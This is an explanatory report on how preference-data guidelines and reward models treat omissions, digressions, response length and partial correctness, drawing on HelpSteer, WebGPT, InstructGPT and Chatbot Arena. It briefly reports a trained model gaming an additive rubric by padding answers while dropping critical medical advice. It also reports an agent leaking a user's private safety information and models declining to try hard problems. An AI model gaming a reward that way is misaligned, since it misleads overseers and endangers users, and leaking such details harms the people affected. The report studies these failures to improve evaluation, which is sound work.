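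The researchers used a language model to select questions that express a single need and require a detailed answer. They excluded questions that combine several distinct parts or need only one fact, so the Eiffel Tower prompt would probably not qualify. The dataset therefore provides little evidence about the prompts where a response is most likely to skip a part.

They then scored answers on nine criteria, using automatic tools. For completeness, a language model judged from 1 to 5 whether the answer addressed everything the question asked. This method was about 70% accurate on a biomedical test set. Finally, they took a sample of 5,074 comparisons and fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the preferred answer from the differences in scores:

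P(A preferred to B) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₉d₉)

Each d is answer A's lead over answer B on one criterion, each w is the weight that the regression gives to that criterion, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The weights were:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
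| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

If two answers differed only by one point in completeness, the more complete one would have about a 60% chance of being preferred. All nine criteria together predicted the preferred answer 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-4o predicted it 69% of the time by judging the answers directly.

This is some evidence that people favour more complete answers, but the exact weight is not very reliable. The criteria are not all on the same scale, so a bigger weight does not always mean a bigger effect. The negative weight for relevance is also odd. Jahan and colleagues suggest that long, overly detailed answers may score well for relevance without being popular. Or relevance and completeness may overlap too much for the regression to separate their effects. Forum voters also reward things that none of the nine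 criteria capture, such as humour.

### When leaving something out is right

More information can make a response worse, even if all of it is true and on topic. *PrivacyAlign*, which was designed around this problem, has 1,350 pairs of messages that AI agents wrote on a user's behalf, with judgements from 599 raters. Raters can mark each message as "Leaks Sensitive Information", "Misses Relevant Information", both or neither. They must describe each problem they mark in at least six words, so a rater who reports an omission has to say what is missing.

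In one case, an aid worker asks an agent to email a logistics officer about households that need extra food rations. The email should include each household's family size and registration number. One response includes only these details, while the other adds medical notes from the same records, including measurements of malnourished children. All three raters preferred the shorter email. The rater whose full answers are published marked neither email as missing anything, but marked the longer one as leaking health information.

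The medical notes are broadly relevant because they explain why the households need food, but the officer can deliver the rations without them. Whether a response is complete therefore depends on who will read it and what they need it for, as well as on the subject. Sometimes the user limits what the response should include. In another scenario, a manager asks for a message telling the HR director only the high-level reason for an employee's absence, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's message revealed that the employee was in a safehouse under police protection.

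Raters agreed less about omissions than about leaks. Two raters gave the same answer 75.8% of the time for omissions and 78.4% for leaks, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.12 for omissions, compared with 0.56 for leaks. Much of this gap arises because raters marked only 16.5% of responses as missing something. Two people ticking the box at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time, which leaves little room for agreement above chance. Still, 75.8% is not far above 72%, so a single rater's judgement that something is missing is weak evidence.

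Omissions became more common when the training signal left them out. The researchers trained one reward model on raters' preferences and leak labels, but not on the omission labels, which they thought too sparse to learn from. Training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model, with this reward model cut its leak rate from 56.1% to 27.8%, but the share of its responses that omitted something relevant rose from 53.4% to 62.4%. The researchers also tried a model judge that could read the raters' labels and explanations for each prompt, including those about omissions. With this judge, leaks fell to 28.6% and omissions to 51.2%. The two methods differ in other ways, so the omission labels may not explain the whole difference.

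### Do raters notice what is missing?

Raters may miss omissions more often than false statements, because an omission leaves nothing in the text for them to question. No published experiment seems to have tested this by planting both in chat responses and comparing how often raters for preference data catch each.

AI models do show this weakness. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models review lists of acceptable answers. The models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones, though the gap was closer to threefold after subtracting false alarms. To find a missing item, the reviewer has to think of it independently, which is as hard as writing the list. Fox and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested eight designs of model judge on pairs of medical notes that differed by one fault. The judges scored the faulty note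 lower 79–94% of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, but only 50–63% of the time when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50%.

People may catch omissions about as often as objective errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians did so. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, so they missed most faults of both kinds. Four faulty drafts are too few to rule out a moderate difference between omissions and errors, and editing a reply is a different task from choosing between two responses.

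Comparing responses probably helps raters notice omissions. The *PrivacyAlign* raters did not see the records that the agent had used, so they judged omissions largely by what the other response contained. A rater comparing responses A and B about the Eiffel Tower has the same advantage, because A names the builder. If neither response named the builder, the rater would have to notice the gap from the prompt alone, and neither response would lose the comparison because of it.

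Making a checklist before reading the response may help more. Fox and colleagues had a model list the important facts from each consultation without seeing the note, then check separately whether each fact appeared in the note. On a fresh set of notes, this method ranked the note with an omission below the intact version 79% of the time. The best judge without a checklist did so 53% to 65% of the time. Giving a judge the list but still asking for one overall score produced only about a third of the improvement. The most sensitive checklist method, a single long prompt, caught only 37% of notes with omissions when it judged them one at a time. Human raters may not benefit as much, but the result supports checking each part of a request separately before giving an overall rating.

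## How do raters treat digressions and extra detail?

Response A in the Eiffel Tower example gives all three facts and adds a paragraph on world fairs. How a rater should treat that paragraph depends on what it contains. Here are three invented versions:

| Content of the extra paragraph | Kind of material |
|---|---|
| The tower was the entrance to the 1889 world's fair in Paris, which marked 100 years since the French Revolution | Useful background that nobody asked for |
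| The first world's fair took place in London in 1851, in a glass building called the Crystal Palace | Irrelevant material |
| Eiffel's company built the tower, which opened in 1889 and is 330 metres tall | Repetition |

The first version explains why the tower opened in 1889. The second is a digression, like the paragraph about world fairs in the original example. The third only repeats the answer. All three make the response longer, so a rater with length bias, who simply likes long responses, would reward any of them, even the repetition.

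Raters for *HelpSteer2* judge verbosity relative to the request, so 200 words would be a lot for a yes-or-no question but very little for an essay. The verbosity score does not show whether the extra words are useful, because Wang and colleagues have raters give the same score whether the length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail".

### Rules for extra material

Guidelines differ most over useful background. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI gave it the most credit. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. Their raters weighed five things when choosing between two answers, roughly in this order:

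1. whether the answer contains unsupported information
2. whether it answers the core question
3. whether it adds other helpful information, which need not answer the question directly
4. how coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors
5. how much irrelevant information it contains

Irrelevant information comes last, although raters could give it more weight in extreme cases. Three other sets of guidelines take different approaches:

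| Guidelines | Irrelevant material | Repetition | Useful background | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, for OpenAssistant | Penalised if it hides the answer and fills much of the reply | No specific rule | Welcome if it expands on the request, but not too much | Must not affect the ranking |
| Wang and colleagues, for *HelpSteer2* | Tick-box under correctness | Tick-box under coherence | Raises the verbosity score | Judged against what the user expects |
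| Wang and colleagues, for *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Lowers coherence | Lowers coherence | Counts in a response's favour if it makes the answer clearer | Only breaks ties |

Suppose a rater compares response A with a plain response that gives only the same three facts. If the extra paragraph is useful background, Nakano and colleagues' order of priorities favours response A. If it is a digression, the plain response should win, since the two are otherwise equal. Under LAION's rules, even a digression might not count against response A if the three facts come first and are easy to find.

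The rules for *HelpSteer3-Preference* are harder to apply. Raters should generally prefer a response with relevant explanations that make it clearer, but a response gets the top helpfulness score only if it has no unnecessary information. A rater who finds the extra background in one response pleasant but unnecessary could call the two responses equal overall. Under one passage, the rater can then choose based on length, but it doesn't specify whether shorter or longer is better. Under another, raters should slightly prefer the shorter of two tied responses. Raters who remember different passages could therefore choose different responses.

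*HelpSteer3-Preference* moved irrelevant material from correctness to coherence, which also made the penalty for it clearer. On the 0-to-4 correctness scale in *HelpSteer2*, the descriptions of the top three scores don't mention irrelevant material. A rater could tick the box for response A's digression and still give the response a 4, because everything it says is true and nothing is missing. The newer 1-to-5 coherence scale allows a small amount of irrelevant content at 4 and a significant amount at 3. Response A would probably get a 3, since the digression is longer than the answer.

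Some projects don't penalise digressions when rating relevance. In *SCRIBE* (Fawzi, Swamy and colleagues, 2025), raters marked AI answers to students' questions about feedback on their coursework as relevant or not. An answer that addressed the question counted as relevant even if it also contained extraneous information. Answers failed only if they were vague or unrelated, or missed the core question.

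Relevance under this definition depends on whether the response contains the answer, while the other guidelines also consider how much of the response is about something else. Response A is relevant under this definition, but its digression makes it less relevant under the others. Relevance scores from different projects may therefore measure different things, which also matters for reward models trained on relevance alone.

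### Why the boundary is hard to draw

Relevance, like completeness, depends on the reader. Someone checking a quiz answer needs only the year the Eiffel Tower opened, while a teacher preparing a lesson might be glad to learn about the 1889 fair, unless they already know about it. Both could type the same prompt, and the rater has only the prompt to tell them apart.

How much credit extra detail deserves depends partly on the kind of prompt. About 98% of the comparisons for *WebGPT* used questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. People there usually want to understand something, so it makes sense to credit background that doesn't answer the question directly. Crediting such background makes less sense when the prompt asks for three facts.

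Guidelines can also tell raters whose expectations to use. For verbosity, *HelpSteer2* refers to what a user expects, while *HelpSteer3-Preference* refers to the expectations set in the prompt. The newer wording requires less guessing about the user, but many prompts set no clear expectation, and raters then have to judge by what they would want themselves. Raters agree less about verbosity than about correctness, as discussed in a later section.

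Raters can choose between responses more easily when they judge each one in parts. Before comparing two answers, Nakano and colleagues' raters could mark each claim for relevance to the question and for how well the references supported it. They then compared how much irrelevant information each answer contained before making an overall choice. For response A, a rater could mark the opening date as relevant and the sentence about London in 1851 as irrelevant, instead of giving the whole paragraph one label.

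The researchers trained the reward model only on the raters' final choice, so most of this detail was not used. For most of the project, raters could also skip the marks in 90% of comparisons. Training the model to predict some of the other judgements as well did not significantly improve its accuracy. The marks may still have helped raters notice digressions.

### Do raters prefer longer responses?

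In datasets with detailed guidelines, length is usually only weakly correlated with ratings. In *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the correlation between a response's length and its helpfulness score was 0.20. In *HelpSteer2*, it was 0.08, so length accounts for less than 1% of the variation in helpfulness. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.94.

Wang and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that verbosity influenced the newer raters less. That is possible, but the responses also grew longer, from an average of about 500 characters in the first dataset to 1,500 in the second, and extra detail can help a very short response more. These correlations also combine responses to different prompts, so they don't show how often raters prefer the longer of two responses to the same prompt.

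Direct comparisons of length give mixed results. In the data analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of two or three words. In *SocialArena* (2026), where people compared models' role-playing, the longer response won 51.05% of comparisons, which is close to chance. The researchers partly attribute this to detailed criteria and a required justification for every choice. But the responses were short, and their average difference in length was only 14 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), so a length bias might not have shown up in the results.

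Asking raters to judge separate criteria and explain their choices does not always remove the preference for longer responses. The raters for *PRIMEAPE* did both, yet Mikhailov and colleagues found that those working in Hindi, the language with the strongest preference for length, preferred the longer response for relevance 85.6% of the time. This is surprising because extra text gives a response more chances to go off topic. Perhaps the longer responses addressed the prompts better, or raters formed a good overall impression and carried it over to relevance. The whole project had only 15 raters, so a few people's habits could also have had a large effect.

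Nearly a third of the reasons raters wrote for their choices in *HelpSteer3-Preference* mention length or detail, even though the guidelines say that verbosity should usually have no direct effect. This doesn't prove that raters ignored the rule, because "thorough" may be praise for completeness, and the count combines praise for short responses with praise for long ones.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short. Errors can be harder to spot than brevity because finding them may require knowledge or research.

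### Adjusting votes for length

The largest studies of length use public votes. On Chatbot Arena, people send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the response they prefer. The site ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, which gives a score to each model rather than to each response. Voters have no detailed guidelines, so their choices show what people like without instructions about length.

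In 2024, the site's operators introduced a method called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds the difference in length to the formula, along with differences in the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. With length alone, it looks like this:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γd)

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two models, d is the difference in length between their responses, and γ is the weight given to length in predicting the votes. If γ is zero, knowing the lengths doesn't help predict the winner once we know which models are competing. If γ is positive, the longer response wins more often than we would expect from the models' scores alone.

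The method measures the difference in length relative to the total:

d = (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 0.33 for responses of 40 and 20 tokens but only 0.02 for responses of 520 and 500 tokens, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. This fits the intuition that 20 extra tokens matter more in a short response. The researchers then put the differences for every feature on a common scale to compare the weights.

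Length had a weight of 0.249, far more than lists (0.031), headings (0.024) or bold text (0.019). If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), a response one unit longer than an otherwise equal one would have about a 56% chance of winning. This effect is modest in a single vote, but it adds up for a model whose responses are consistently longer than its rivals'. Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Controlling for length alone moved Grok-2-mini down to 15th.

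Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also describes adjusting its rankings for response length, formatting and loading time, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds controls for emoji and emotional tone to Chatbot Arena's method.

More recent figures come from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 French-language votes, excluding ties. They adjusted for formatting, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary as well as length. A response one standard deviation longer than the other had 8.3% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to about 52%. Bold text had a slightly stronger association with winning, with 11.0% higher odds.

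The two studies' figures for length are not directly comparable, so the smaller one does not show that voters have become less biased. The studies scale length differently, and the French one controls for more features that vary with length. One of these is the share of distinct words in a response, which falls automatically as a text gets longer. Some of the association with length may therefore be attributed to this measure instead. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that length, formatting and this measure overlap too much for their separate estimates to have a simple interpretation.

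Length mattered much more among short answers. The odds of winning rose by 44.6% per standard deviation of length for answers below the median length, compared with 6.3% for those above it. This may help explain why length was more strongly related to helpfulness in the first HelpSteer dataset, whose responses were much shorter.

### More value or a shortcut?

*HELPSTEER* suggests that longer responses may win because they probably contain more relevant information. The results for short answers fit this explanation, since a very short answer is likely to leave out something useful. A long answer may already cover everything, so further text adds less.

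Raters may also use length as a shortcut when they don't want to read everything. *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges that some users of the French site may not read both responses carefully, and may rely on cues such as length, tone or formatting. A long response looks as if more work went into it. The results for short answers fit this explanation, since the same amount of extra text lengthens a short answer proportionally more and is easier to notice.

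A reward model that favours length could be learning to reward either completeness or padding. Models often write longer responses after training on human preferences, as a later section discusses, and this is more likely to be an improvement if the reward model favours completeness than if it favours padding.

A length-controlled ranking can show how much a model's position depends on writing more than its rivals. If a model keeps its place after the adjustment, length probably doesn't explain its lead. But the adjustment can't show whether the extra words were useful. Response A is longer than response B because it names the builder and includes a paragraph on world fairs. The formula counts the words in both additions the same way. If voters chose A because they wanted the builder's name, controlling for length could remove some of the credit A deserved.

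The adjustment also doesn't show what would happen if a model wrote less. A good writer would cut the paragraph on world fairs and keep the builder's name, but the formula only estimates the average advantage associated with extra length and subtracts it. LMSYS gives the example of a response that works through a reasoning problem step by step. The steps make the response longer and may also make it better, so the data can't fully separate the effect of length from that of quality.

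Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that removing the influence of length and formatting brought a ranking closer to measures of ability that don't depend on votes. It should have done so if length and formatting were only distractions. Their original ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what models can do, and the fully adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.64. The adjusted ranking also matched five of the six more specialised benchmarks less closely. Only 38 models appeared in both the ranking and the index, and fewer in most of the other comparisons, so the differences may be due to chance. The benchmarks also measure ability, not how pleasant answers are to read. Still, the results don't support the common assumption that a style-controlled ranking is closer to the truth.

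Voters who continue a conversation see more evidence about each model, so they might rely less on appearances. The association between bold text and winning fell from 15.8% in single exchanges to 3.1% in longer conversations. For length, it fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that length carries something of value. But voters choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different requests or read more carefully from the start.

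Controlled experiments could settle more of the question. Researchers could make three equally long versions of one response by adding useful background, irrelevant material or repetition. If raters preferred all three to the original, that would be strong evidence that they use length as a shortcut. If they preferred only the version with useful background, they would be responding to content. Random assignment would also prevent differences between models or prompts from distorting the result.

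*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used altered responses to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena to study preferences for length, structure and jargon. It focused mainly on reward models, whose preferences for the altered responses differed systematically from people's. Experiments on reward models are therefore a poor substitute for testing human raters, even though they are cheap to run.

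## How are errors, omissions and digressions weighed against each other?

A response is partly correct when it mixes right and wrong information, or does only part of the task correctly. In the Eiffel Tower example, responses B and C are both partly correct. Each gets two of the three facts right, but B leaves out the builder and C gives the wrong height. A rater choosing between them has to decide whether an omission is worse than an error. If response A is also an option, the rater has to decide how much to penalize a digression.

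### Partial correctness

Read strictly, the five-point scale for correctness and completeness in *HelpSteer3-Preference* penalizes an error more than an omission. A response with a small gap can still get a 4 if nothing in it is misleading or made up, but one that mixes right and wrong information gets a 3. Response B can therefore get a 4, while response C can get at most a 3.

Wang and colleagues don't state this as a principle, and raters may not read the scale so closely. The description of a 4 also mentions a task attempted mostly successfully, which could apply to response C. A rater who remembered only that phrase might give both responses a 4.

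For comparisons, Wang and colleagues tell raters to go by the overall impact of the mistakes, not by how many there are. Their example is the question of who won Euro 2024, the European men's football championship:

| | Winner | Date of final | City | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Spain | 14 July | Berlin | |
| Response 1 | Spain | 13 July | Munich | 2 |
| Response 2 | England | 14 July | Berlin | 1 |

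Response 1 should rank higher because the user asked who won and it names the right team, even though it has more errors than Response 2 and gets only one of its three facts right. If the user had asked when and where the final took place, Response 2 would rank higher because it gets both right.

Response 1's errors are in the date and city, which the user didn't ask for, so the single word "Spain" would have been a better answer. The errors matter more if the user copies the whole sentence into an article than if they only want to settle a bet.

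Judging errors by their impact makes sense but is harder to do consistently than counting them. Two raters can agree that a response contains two errors and still disagree about how much harm those errors do. The correctness scale also makes counting tempting, since a response with two wrong facts out of three looks "mostly wrong", which would be a 2.

Some projects avoid the problem by leaving out the difficult pairs. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well model judges check whether responses follow instructions, had its raters remove ambiguous pairs. These included pairs in which both responses broke the same requirement and the supposedly worse response broke it less seriously. Removing them makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the test then offers little evidence about how to weigh a small violation against a large one.

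### Three orders of priority

Guidelines can settle some conflicts in advance by ranking the criteria. Here are the orders for *WebGPT*, for the final evaluations of InstructGPT and for *HelpSteer3-Preference*:

| Priority | *WebGPT* | InstructGPT | *HelpSteer3-Preference* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsupported information | Truthfulness and harmlessness | Overall helpfulness |
| 2 | Whether it answers the core question | Helpfulness | Correctness and completeness |
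| 3 | Other helpful information | | Coherence and clarity |
| 4 | Coherence and citation errors | | Length |
| 5 | Irrelevant information | | Complexity of language |

In *WebGPT*, a claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. Raters had to judge how trustworthy the references were before they judged the claims. Nakano and colleagues did not ask raters to research whether claims were true, because they thought this would be difficult and subjective. A true but obscure fact could therefore count against an answer if it had no reference, and a false claim could pass if a seemingly reliable page repeated it.

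Putting support first suits a system that writes answers from web pages, since a user can check a reference. But Nakano and colleagues wanted raters to follow the order only roughly and use their best judgement. They also doubted that their detailed criteria matched what ordinary users want. When they compared the model's answers with popular answers from Reddit, they removed the references and hired new raters. These raters had no order of priority to follow. They compared the answers' accuracy and coherence, then chose the one that would be more helpful to the person who asked.

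The order for InstructGPT has an exception. Raters should choose the more helpful response if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It is much more helpful than the other response.
- It is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task is not in a high-stakes area, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

Suppose a user asks how to make sourdough bread. A full recipe that slightly understates the rising time should be rated higher than two accurate but vague sentences. If the user instead asked how to take a medicine, and the detailed response slightly misstated the time between doses, the vague response should be rated higher because the third condition fails. The rater still has to decide what "much" and "slightly" mean.

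When two responses are about equally helpful but are untruthful or harmful in different ways, raters should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the people it will affect most in the real world. If the task doesn't make clear which one that is, they should mark a tie. The impact rule in *HelpSteer3-Preference* is similar, but it concerns failure to answer the question rather than harm to the user.

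The order for *HelpSteer3-Preference* is less of an order than it looks. Its top criterion, helpfulness, is an overall rating that already takes the other four into account, along with anything else the rater thinks relevant. The lower criteria therefore matter mainly when two responses have similar helpfulness scores. The gap between those scores also limits how strong a preference the rater can record:

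| Preference | Gap in helpfulness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0 to 1 | The difference is minor or a matter of taste |
| Better | 1 to 2 | One response follows some instructions and the other follows none |
| Much better | 2 or more | One response is entirely correct and the other has a major mistake |

These ranges overlap, so a one-point gap can mean "slightly better" or "better", and a two-point gap can mean "better" or "much better". Raters can reject both responses only if neither scores above 2 for helpfulness.

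None of this settles whether an error is worse than an omission, because both belong to the same criterion. The guidelines for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, also put both made-up information and critical omissions under correctness. Its raters ranked four responses at a time, mainly by correctness and helpfulness. They used secondary criteria to separate close responses, and could declare a tie only in exceptional cases after trying those too. By contrast, the priority orders for *WebGPT* and InstructGPT put a bad claim and an unanswered question on different levels.

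Other recent guidelines leave more of the weighing to raters. For the overall choice, Mikhailov and colleagues simply asked raters which response was most helpful and satisfactory for the user. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters compared long research reports written by AI. The researchers deliberately set no fixed weights, because they wanted the data to capture how people balance the criteria for different questions. If the criteria pointed in different directions, raters could fall back on an order:

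1. whether the report answers the question actually asked
2. how useful it is
3. how complete it is
4. how coherent it is

The researchers put coherence last because a fluent report is of little use if it doesn't answer the question. Raters consider accuracy mainly as part of usefulness, where they look for claims with evidence and references that a reader can check, so it isn't ranked separately. A complete report with a few doubtful claims might therefore do better here than under the rules for *WebGPT*.

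### Ranking the Eiffel Tower responses

To apply the *WebGPT* order to the three Eiffel Tower responses, suppose that each comes with reliable references for everything it gets right, including the paragraph on world fairs. The rater would go through the criteria like this:

| Criterion | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported information | None | None | The height |
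| Core question answered? | Yes | Two parts of three | Two parts correctly, one wrongly |
| Other helpful information | Perhaps the world fairs | None | None |
| Coherence and citations | Good | Good | Good, unless it cites a page for the wrong height |
| Irrelevant information | Probably a paragraph | None | None |

Response C ranks last on the first criterion. Response A beats B on the second because it names the builder. A's digression counts only under the last criterion, after the order A, B, C is already settled. A rater could still put B above A if the digression were long enough to count as an extreme case, in which irrelevant information can have a higher priority.

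The result also depends on the references. If response C cited a reliable-looking page that gave the height as 230 metres, a rater who didn't know the correct height might accept the claim as supported. The rater would then see C as answering every part of the question without a digression, and could rank it first.

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the rater begins by scoring each response. These scores seem reasonable:

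| Response | Correctness and completeness | Coherence | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 or 4 | 5 | 3 or 4 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Response A can't get a 5 for helpfulness because it includes unnecessary information. Response B could get a 4 because it is mostly helpful, or a 3 because it doesn't fully satisfy the user.

If A and B both get a 4 for helpfulness, the rater then compares correctness and completeness, and prefers A because it follows every instruction in the prompt. How strongly to prefer A is less clear. With equal helpfulness scores, the rater can only choose "slightly better", but the guidelines also call for "much better" when one response follows all the instructions and the other does not. To choose "much better", the rater would have to lower B's helpfulness to 2, which seems harsh for a response with two correct facts out of three.

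Response A also beats C, by one point. The rater can call A "slightly better" or "better". A rater who considers an error of 100 metres a major mistake could lower C's score and choose "much better".

The choice between B and C is the hardest. If B gets a 4, it wins on helpfulness. If both get a 3, Wang and colleagues direct raters to two aspects of correctness: which response best fulfils all the requests, and which is less affected by false or misleading statements. C attempts all three parts, while B contains nothing false. The guidelines list instruction following before accuracy but don't make clear whether it takes precedence or whether a wrong answer counts as fulfilling a request. B seems the better choice, because the user can see that it omits the builder's name but has no reason to doubt the wrong height in C.

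The two sets of guidelines could also disagree about response A. Suppose its paragraph on world fairs gave the wrong year for the London fair, and the references didn't support that year. A would then lose to B on the first criterion under a strict reading of the *WebGPT* order, because B contains nothing unsupported. A would probably still win under the rule about impact, because the mistake concerns something the user never asked about.

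### Admitting ignorance

LAION tells OpenAssistant's raters to rank an "I don't know" reply below factually correct replies and above factually incorrect ones. This fits the reasoning for preferring response B to C, because people may rely on a wrong answer but know to look elsewhere when they get none.

LAION's rule is harder to apply to partly correct replies. Suppose a third response to the question about Euro 2024 says that the model's knowledge ends in May 2023, before the tournament. It should rank above the response that names England. But the response that names Spain also gets the date and city wrong, so a literal reading of the rule might rank it below the third response too, even though it is the only one that tells the user who won. Judging errors by their impact would avoid this result.

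Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that admits it lacks recent knowledge. Raters should not lower its correctness score, as long as it explains this limit properly. A response that correctly names Spain should still win the comparison, because it does more of what the user asked. The exemption covers only a lack of recent knowledge, not a refusal without good reason.

If raters applied the *WebGPT* order of priorities strictly, an answer of only "I don't know" would beat a correct and useful answer with one unsupported remark. The first answer contains no unsupported information, so the rater would never get to consider whether it answered the question. Nakano and colleagues presumably did not want this, and they asked raters to use their best judgement, which allows raters to avoid it.

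One way to handle the problem is to score truth and usefulness separately. Nakano and colleagues did this when they tested their model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of misconceptions. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative. Their best model's answers were true 75% of the time but both true and informative only 54% of the time, so about a fifth of its answers were true but uninformative.

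In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives a ranking that also takes confidence into account:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Hedging therefore makes a right answer slightly worse and a wrong answer slightly better. The document describes how models should behave, but raters could use the same ranking. The document also advises leaving out a detail if the model is unsure of it and the response doesn't need it. The response that named Spain would have been better without the date and city.

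An admission of ignorance can also be an excuse for not trying. In a Model Spec example about a difficult maths problem, OpenAI treats an honest but failed attempt as a minor issue. Replying only that the question is too hard counts as a violation, as does a confident wrong solution. A rater who sees only the final text may struggle to tell whether the model couldn't answer or made little effort.

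Rankings leave open how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Numerical scoring has to settle this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common method that gives a reward for a correct answer, nothing for declining to answer and a penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and the chance of being right is p, then answering has an expected score of:

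p − λ(1 − p)

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer loses λ, the expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than λ ÷ (1 + λ). That means more than 50% with a penalty of 1, and more than 90% with a penalty of 9. With no penalty, even a wild guess is worth making.

Any positive penalty is consistent with LAION's ranking, so even ratings that follow it perfectly don't show how cautious a model should be. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state the required confidence in their instructions. A developer could set a high level for medical questions and a low one for film suggestions. A later section covers how scoring affects whether models say they don't know.

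### Ordered rules, sums and thresholds

The guidelines described so far mix three ways of combining criteria. With a strict order, raters compare responses on the most important criterion first and move to the next only if the responses are tied. An additive score is the sum of the points for each criterion, sometimes weighted. With a pass-or-fail threshold, a response fails if it falls below a minimum on any criterion.

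These methods can all choose different winners. Suppose a user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle, and a rater scores three responses from 1 to 5:

| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Relevance | Total | At least 3 on everything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: correct, but skips several steps | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | No |
| Y: thorough, with one small slip and a long digression on hard water | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 | No |
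| Z: adequate in every way | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | Yes |

If accuracy comes first, X wins. Y has the highest total, and only Z passes a threshold of 3 on everything.

The argument for a strict order is that no amount of extra detail can make up for a false statement. A strict order also makes decisions easy to explain. But it ignores the size of a difference, so X's one-point lead in accuracy outweighs Y's three-point lead in completeness. The exception in the InstructGPT guidelines covers this kind of case, and Y would probably win under it because Y is much more helpful, only slightly less accurate and not about a high-stakes subject.

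An additive score takes the size of every difference into account, but somebody has to choose the weights. For example, response X might score 5 on accuracy and 5 on the other criteria combined, while response Y scores 4 and 7. They tie at 15 if accuracy counts double, but X wins 20 to 19 if it counts triple. With a heavy enough weight on one criterion, the sum works much like a strict order in which that criterion is compared first.

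Additive scores are also useful for training because they give partial credit. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), when the reward was 1 or 0 for the final answer, every response in many groups scored 0, so the model could not learn which responses in those groups were better. Adding up points for separate requirements avoided this and gave the best results on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

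A response can make up for a serious omission with easy points, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows with medical questions. The researchers trained a small model on the weighted sum of many separate requirements, each checked by an AI judge. The model's score on requirements of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral was clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

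The researchers also edited answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the training score changed. Naming an additional item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it. An additive score can therefore rise far more for a digression than it falls for a critical omission. The researchers blame how the score adds up the medical requirements, not the requirements themselves, because combining them differently recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria.

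A threshold prevents this kind of trade. It makes most sense when one fault spoils the whole response, as with a program that won't run. But a threshold can't rank two responses that both pass or both fail, and the result depends heavily on the minimum score chosen. In the kettle example, all three responses would pass if the minimum were 2, and none would pass if it were 4.

*AdvancedIF* (2025) compared all-or-nothing scoring with partial credit in training a model to follow complex instructions. One example prompt asks for a list of hiking trails and sets seven requirements. The response meets six of them, but its headings are only bold when they should also be italic and underlined. It would score 6 out of 7 with partial credit and 0 with all-or-nothing scoring.

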